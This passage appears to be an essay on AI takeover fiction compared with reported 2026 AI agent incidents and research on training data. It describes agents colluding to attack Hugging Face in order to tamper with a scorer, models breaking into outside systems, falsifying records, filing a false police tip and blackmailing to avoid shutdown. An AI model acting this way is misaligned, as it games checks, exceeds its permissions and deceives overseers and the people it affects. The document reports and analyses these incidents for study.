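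Some players enjoyed that freedom. One reviewer quoted in 50 Years of Text Games deliberately chose the paths that made Galatea a person. Others were uneasy. Short writes that much of her feedback came from people who listed the endings they had found and asked whether they had them all. Her reply, "No, but it doesn't matter", usually didn't reassure them.

### An attack without a culprit

Officials facing a real crisis can't choose the explanation they like best. RAND, an American policy research organization, ran its two-hour Robot Insurgency exercise four times starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the US president on security.

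In the first of two turns, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants have to advise the president anyway, and they wanted very different things depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | What participants thought the United States should do |
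|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI system that nobody controls | Work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading |

The United States can't easily prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. If it mistakenly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack and threatened it, it would waste effort and antagonize a partner it badly needed.

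The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, meaning AI programs that act on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. Participants in all four sessions wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted experts who could explain how such an AI thinks, and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

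The uncertainty was most useful because it led participants to suggest measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Participants would have had less reason to look for such measures if the scenario had named the culprit at the start.

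RAND's organizers had put attribution on the list of questions for the first turn, so it is less impressive that the participants asked who did it. RAND had no comparison group that knew the culprit from the beginning, so it can't show how much the uncertainty changed anyone's thinking. People at an exercise about advanced AI may also suspect an AI sooner than a real committee would.

### Why a second explanation can help

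Psychologists have better evidence that thinking about alternatives improves judgment. Imagining one outcome tends to make it seem more likely, as John Carroll found in an election experiment. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested whether explaining a second possibility would undo this effect.

They gave 307 students at Indiana University information about two firefighters, one successful and one not. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the information showed no link between taking risks and doing well. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters. Others explained why they might make worse ones, or why risk-taking might make no difference. A control group did math problems. Afterwards everyone rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

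Students who had explained only why risk-takers do better gave an average rating of 10.12, compared with 5.87 for those who had explained only why risk-takers do worse and 8.24 for the control group. Other students explained two of the possibilities. Their averages fell between 8.24 and 8.93, not significantly different from the control group's, regardless of which two they had explained or in what order.

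Hirt and Markman conclude that working out a second explanation prompts people to look for others on their own. When the students who had explained two possibilities wrote down their reasons, they were just as likely to mention a possibility they had not explained as one they had. They weren't just averaging the two explanations, because those who explained a positive link and no link did not give higher ratings than those who explained a negative link and no link. Nor were they giving up in confusion, since they were as confident as everyone else. The third experiment showed that the effect depends on how plausible the alternative seems, so an implausible explanation for the dead flood sensors, such as aliens, probably wouldn't help.

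Another paper, *Considering the opposite*, compared ways of making people think about the other side. Telling people to consider the opposite worked better than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and so did materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. This suggests that putting two good explanations into a story may achieve more than adding a preface that asks readers to keep an open mind.

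But Hirt and Markman's students had to write out both explanations, and a reader of an ambiguous story doesn't. Someone who finds Edgar sinister can finish the game without working out how an innocent Edgar would behave. Writing the second explanation also didn't show the students what was true. It only brought them back to roughly the control group's view, which was that risk-takers did somewhat better. Nothing in the file supported that view, though it may be true of fire fighters in general.

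### Does literature make people more comfortable with doubt?

Some researchers have proposed that, more broadly, reading fiction reduces people's eagerness for a definite answer, which psychologists call the need for closure. In *Opening the Closed Mind*, Djikic, Oatley and Moldoveanu (2013) randomly assigned 100 people to read either a short story or an essay, matched for length, difficulty and interest. Participants then rated statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" (Lake Tahoe News, *Study reading novels makes people better thinkers*, 2013). Story readers reported a lower need for closure than essay readers, and the difference was particularly large among people who read a lot.

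The finding did not hold up in a later test. In *Opening the closed mind?* (2022), Wimmer, Currie and colleagues had 111 students read either two literary short stories or two essays. The groups did not differ in their need for closure or on any of the added measures of creativity and openness. How much participants had read over their lives made no difference either. The study was not an exact repeat of the first experiment, and neither was large, so a small effect could exist. But one positive result and one null result are weak evidence that stories make people tolerate doubt.

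Both experiments also compared fiction with essays, when the relevant comparison is between stories that explain their events and stories that don't. *Effects of exposure to literary narrative fiction* (2017) came closer, because it varied how many gaps a text left for readers to fill. But it studied how well people understand other minds, not how many explanations readers keep open.

Mitchell makes a related argument about two programs that use the same language models. Players can rewrite *AI Dungeon*'s replies, so they never have to reconsider how they understand the story. In Jason Rohrer's *Project December*, the player talks to AI characters through a mock computer terminal from 1982, with very little explanation. Each character has a limited lifespan that the player sets beforehand and can't extend. Mitchell thinks this lack of information and control slows players down and leads them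 to reflect on the technology.

This is a critic's interpretation, and he did not measure what players thought. The design also favors one view of what the characters are. Rohrer added a command that kills a character but first lets it have a last word. Mitchell says this helps create the feeling that the AI has a personality, so players may be reflecting mainly on the explanation Rohrer has made most vivid.

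### How readers fill the gap

When an author leaves something out, readers often supply it without noticing. The Electronic Literature Directory's entry on *Galatea* describes Galatea as a sculpted woman who "simply willed herself to life". The game's placard presents her waking as unexplained, though a particular conversation may suggest the entry's version. If a reference work can fill a gap this way, ordinary players are likely to do it too, and when the story is about AI, many of them will fill it with ideas from *The Terminator*.

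The discussion of *Edgar* shows how easily an open story can fit opinions that people already hold. One player thought its moral was that people should never use technology for anything. Another thought it was about how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, and a third insisted that the real problem was concentrated power. A fourth complained that the game repeated an argument about AI safety that everyone had heard a million times. Nothing Edgar did forced any of them to give up a theory, though players who chose to post comments may have had stronger opinions than most.

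Uncertainty doesn't always make people cautious. In RAND's exercise, participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. A story that leaves a machine's motives open could similarly lead readers to assume the worst. That might be sensible when a mistake could be fatal, but it carries its own risks and doesn't make the worst explanation more likely.

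An open story is also harder to correct. Suppose an author writes that the drainage system switched off its sensors because engineers scored it on keeping alarms silent. An engineer could reply that her city has scored its system that way for years and the sensors have stayed on. The author might have an answer, but they would be arguing about how such systems behave. If the author leaves the cause open, the engineer has no claim to dispute, and readers can keep their own explanations whatever she reports.

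### Which observation would separate the explanations?

Ambiguity is more useful when people can try to resolve it. According to Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998), the scientist John Platt recommended a method he called strong inference, in which a researcher thinks of several plausible explanations, then collects data that distinguish between them. Ambiguous stories can supply the explanations, but many give readers no way to test them.

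This suggests judging any story that leaves its cause open by whether it lets the player find out, or at least say, which observation would distinguish between the explanations.

| | What is open | What would help | Can the player get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Edgar* | Whether Edgar is literal-minded or scheming | Exact building times, and any list of things it has orders to report | No |
| *Galatea* | What she is and why she woke | Nothing, because the answer changes with the conversation | No |
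| RAND, first turn | Who attacked | Where the attacking programs came from | Only by waiting for the next briefing |
| RAND, second turn | What the AI agents want | What they make in the factories they control | No |

One of *Edgar*'s players raised a good question about the building times, though players can't ask it in the game. The reports may have rounded the times to 54 days, hiding a few minutes saved by using people's bodies. If so, Edgar was ruthlessly following an order to be quick. If the times were exactly equal, Edgar harmed people for no gain in speed, and a reader has more reason to suspect malice or a joke.

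*Galatea* fails the test completely, though that isn't an artistic flaw. Short wanted a game that would produce a different story for each player, and a hidden true answer would have turned it into the puzzle she was trying to avoid. But the game would be a bad model for investigating a real AI system, whose past doesn't change when an investigator asks a different question.

RAND's exercise does better, because the participants said they needed to trace the attack. But they got the answer a week later in the story, whatever they had advised. RAND is considering letting future participants analyze and attribute the attack themselves. They could then make the mistakes that real investigators make, such as stopping as soon as the evidence fits their favorite suspect.

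At the end, the facilitator asks participants to look back at their first decisions, but by then they know the culprit. Roese and Vohs (2012) warn that hindsight can make people focus on a single cause and become overconfident in their judgment. They report that asking people to consider other causes can reduce the problem. A facilitator could also have everyone write down, before the second briefing, how likely they think each suspect is to be the culprit, so that nobody can later claim to have known all along.

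Games can teach people to look for evidence against their own theory. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that people trained with games designed to reduce biased thinking made better decisions in a later case exercise. Their written answers suggested that this was because they were less inclined to look only for supporting evidence. But those games warn players about the bias, let them practice, and give them personal feedback. *Edgar* never tells players whether they have judged it correctly, so it can't train them in the same way.

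The drainage story could pass the test without losing its mystery. Suppose the operator reads the log and finds that the flood sensors are off. The reader considers three explanations equally likely: the system wanted the alarms silent, an intruder used its account, or the system disconnected the sensors because they were faulty. The nine flooded streets don't help the reader choose, because they would flood in all three cases.

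Then an engineer proposes running a copy of the system through the same storm, with working sensors and no outside connection. If the system wanted silent alarms, the copy would probably switch off the sensors again, with perhaps a 90 percent chance. If an intruder or a fault was responsible, the chance might be 5 percent in each case. If the copy did switch them off, the probability that the system wanted silent alarms would rise from one in three to 90 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)).

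The numbers are invented, but a reader can see why this test would help and why another description of the flood would not. The author could even end the story before the engineer runs the test. To know whom to blame, readers would need different evidence, such as an old email showing that someone warned the managers about the scoring and they told her to leave it alone.

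## How the stories compare with recorded AI incidents

The drainage works and its command log are invented, but since the summer of 2026 we have had real logs to compare with such stories. Several AI companies disclosed that year that their systems had broken into other people's computers. These incidents can be evidence about AI in a way that a story can't, because nobody arranged them to make a good plot.

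### The Hugging Face breach

On July 8, OpenAI started a test of hacking ability that used tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for other agents. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

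Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt reconstructed these events from OpenAI's records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21. The players in RAND's exercise also had to wait a week to learn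 that AI agents were behind an attack, but in the real incident, the agents' developer was among those who didn't know.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behavior to May and concluded that it was as much an alignment failure as a security failure.

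### What the agents were after

The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets and did not know they were hacking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would check their methods as well as their answers. The Hindustan Times was still repeating the simpler story about a stolen answer key in November.

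Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the group's research on cheating would be useful, and because they tended to help their "peers". More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

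This is good evidence about motives, but it has gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so they did not study how the behavior began. They also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced the agents. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents.

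### Other incidents

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several more cases from 2026. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations during tests between April and July. In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test. In both cases, a badly set up test had left the model connected to the internet. In June, an OpenAI research agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident became public in September.

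Some incidents are too odd to fit any familiar plot. In July, an Anthropic model made up a murder tip and sent it anonymously to the Philadelphia police. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this on October 9, along with two other cases. One agent submitted a federal form after being told not to, and another got data from a state website without paying for it.

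On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. According to the Hindustan Times, the company said safety training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions might have caused this, but it wasn't sure.

### Which parts of the plot came true

The table compares these incidents with the plot that most people know from films.

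| | The familiar plot | The 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of minds** | One, such as Skynet | In the largest case, about 1,200 agents running on more than one model |
| **Motive** | Hatred, fear or a wish to rule | Where investigators could tell, passing a test |
| **Form** | Robots | Software |
| **How people find out** | The machines attack openly | The developer may notice days later |
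| **Who is at fault** | One inventor or company | Several companies, often through badly arranged tests |

Someone who knew only *The Terminator* would have been wrong on every row of the table. Other stories did better, though they are easy to pick out in hindsight. In one, the drainage system is scored on whether the alarms stay silent, so it switches off the sensors. The agents in OpenAI's test expected a scorer to judge them and spent much of their effort trying to tamper with the scoring. This made them more like the tax adviser who looks for gaps in the rules than Norbert Wiener's literal-minded servants.

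*R.U.R.* and *AI 2027* were right that machines might cooperate with one another against their makers' wishes. But Čapek's robots want to be masters and Agent-4 wants a successor loyal to itself, while the agents on the message board sought passing scores. At least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering their own records. In every such case the investigators saw, the intended target of the deception was the automated scorer, not a person.

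The impossible tasks are enough to explain the agents' cheating without a grievance, because a system that pursues scores has no honest way to get one on such a task. A reader of *Frankenstein* would look for mistreatment and might see it in these tasks, but there is no sign that the agents resented them.

The stories also prepare people badly for how the attack ended, because in a film somebody would have to stop it. This attack faded a week before OpenAI noticed anything on its own systems. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators that investigators identified, and the search had turned up little that would help to fool the scorer.

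Yudkowsky's AI-box games led people to ask whether an AI could persuade its guard to release it. At OpenAI, nobody had to agree to release the AI. It would have been more useful to ask whether anyone had checked that the AI was contained, and nobody had at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A government watching for one reckless inventor could easily miss the same mistake at three large companies.

### What small incidents can show

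None of these incidents was a takeover. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that the world was "already seeing significant loss of control events", and that agents had taken over a big part of OpenAI's computing systems. A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several days but later contained the incident.

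The recorded incidents are evidence that some of the steps that many routes to takeover depend on are possible. They show that a capable system can pursue a score in ways its makers would forbid, and that large numbers of agents can organize themselves without being told to. They provide much less evidence about whether such systems would seek lasting power or could keep it.

The type of test also influenced what happened. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, so it isn't surprising that they misbehaved by hacking. They were also running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Models given other tasks might misbehave in ways that look less like a break-in.

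The record also includes only incidents that someone discovered and a company or journalist made public. AI systems that waited patiently and hid their aims would not appear in it, so their absence from the record in 2026 is weak evidence that there will never be any. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence, in a personal capacity, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. She could be right if more capable systems make fewer visible mistakes, but one incident can't show that.

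### Stories in the training data

Some people worry that takeover stories could help cause what they describe. A language model learns from a vast amount of text, including fiction about murderous machines and essays on why AI might turn against people. When a developer tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave the way that text describes AIs behaving. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* extends the worry to both discussions of AI risk and depictions of people losing control.

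In an experiment Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has said it believes the source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026).

In the company's more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely" got its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they mainly blame gaps in Anthropic's safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and had not prepared the model for situations in which it could act by itself. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it.

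This explanation fits a result from a related scenario about sabotaging research, where the model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety training had taught the model how Claude should behave, so with another name it may have fallen back on what it had read about AI in general.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on invented stories about AI behaving well, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Many of the stories concerned ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail.

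This shows that good stories and documents can help, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work whatever the cause. Anthropic did not train a model without the bad stories, which would have been needed to test whether they were the cause. It also brought misbehavior on similar tests close to zero without using fiction, by training the model on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas.

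### Training models on different accounts of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI and unflattering mentions of other intelligent nonhuman characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. For the third, they added artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly to the ordinary text, and these made up about 1 percent of the training data. For the fourth, they instead added a similar amount about AI systems behaving well.

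They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. They had written documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but none for the other 1,503, which tested whether the lessons carried over. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any further training.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
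|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models worse. Adding more bad examples had only a modest effect, and none on scenarios the documents didn't cover. Good examples had by far the largest effect.

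A model that chose at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the 51 percent in the third row is little evidence that the model favored misaligned choices. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to favor an answer because of its position in the list. Tice and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so this tendency pushes the result towards 50 percent. Part of the difference between the first two rows may therefore come from how the models handled multiple-choice questions. The team also had the resources to train each version only once, and the models were too simple to test on longer tasks that required them to act.

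The effects became more complicated after the models were trained to act as assistants. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model whose training included text about good AI. But the model whose training included text about bad AI throughout chose it only 21 percent of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later.

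That benefit depended on timing. A model given the bad examples only at the end of its initial training made misaligned choices more than 70 percent of the time, and still did so 43 percent of the time after becoming an assistant.

### Fiction or everything else

Tice and colleagues' main experiment cannot show how much of this comes from fiction, because their filter removed novels, news articles and research about AI together. The documents they added were also mixed, including research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. Safety researchers' warnings could have had more influence than *The Terminator*. One of the test scenarios came from the passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

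Tice and colleagues also ran a smaller test using only stories about good AI. Some were rewritten classics, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Others featured an invented kind of virtuous being. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. Tice and colleagues think this was probably because much of their text described scenery and other characters, and because the stories had little to do with the dangerous situations in the test.

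Anthropic had more success with good stories, but it used much more capable models and wrote stories that explained why the AI acted as it did. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of those stories mattered. Neither team tested takeover fiction by itself. A direct test would compare four models: one trained on everything, one trained without takeover novels and films, one without nonfiction about AI risk, and one without either.

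Even if such a test found that takeover fiction did harm, asking novelists to stop writing it would probably be a poor remedy. Adding good examples to the training data worked better than removing all discussion of AI, and developers can do this without removing any novels. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it.

### When later training disagrees

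The good examples may not hold up well under pressure. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose crews for trading ships. They first trained a model on many documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair principles, even when this costs more. They then showed it 8,192 examples in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

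Then they repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with choices that favored profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It still praised the charter in conversation about as often as before, so an interviewer would not have noticed the change.

A model that had learned from its documents to favor profit also changed its behavior after a few contrary examples. This is mildly reassuring about takeover fiction, since developers may be able to overcome its effects with a small amount of later training. It also weakens the hope of making AI safe by giving it better stories. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training, but that training also rewarded good behavior. By contrast, Baines and colleagues deliberately made some of their later training conflict with the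 documents. They also caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading AI companies.

The Hugging Face agents may have been in a similar position, because they could pass their test only by cheating, whatever they had read about AI. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a scoring system if its training rewarded that. An AI trained on stories about honest machines might still switch off the flood sensors if its engineers kept rewarding it when the alarms stayed silent.
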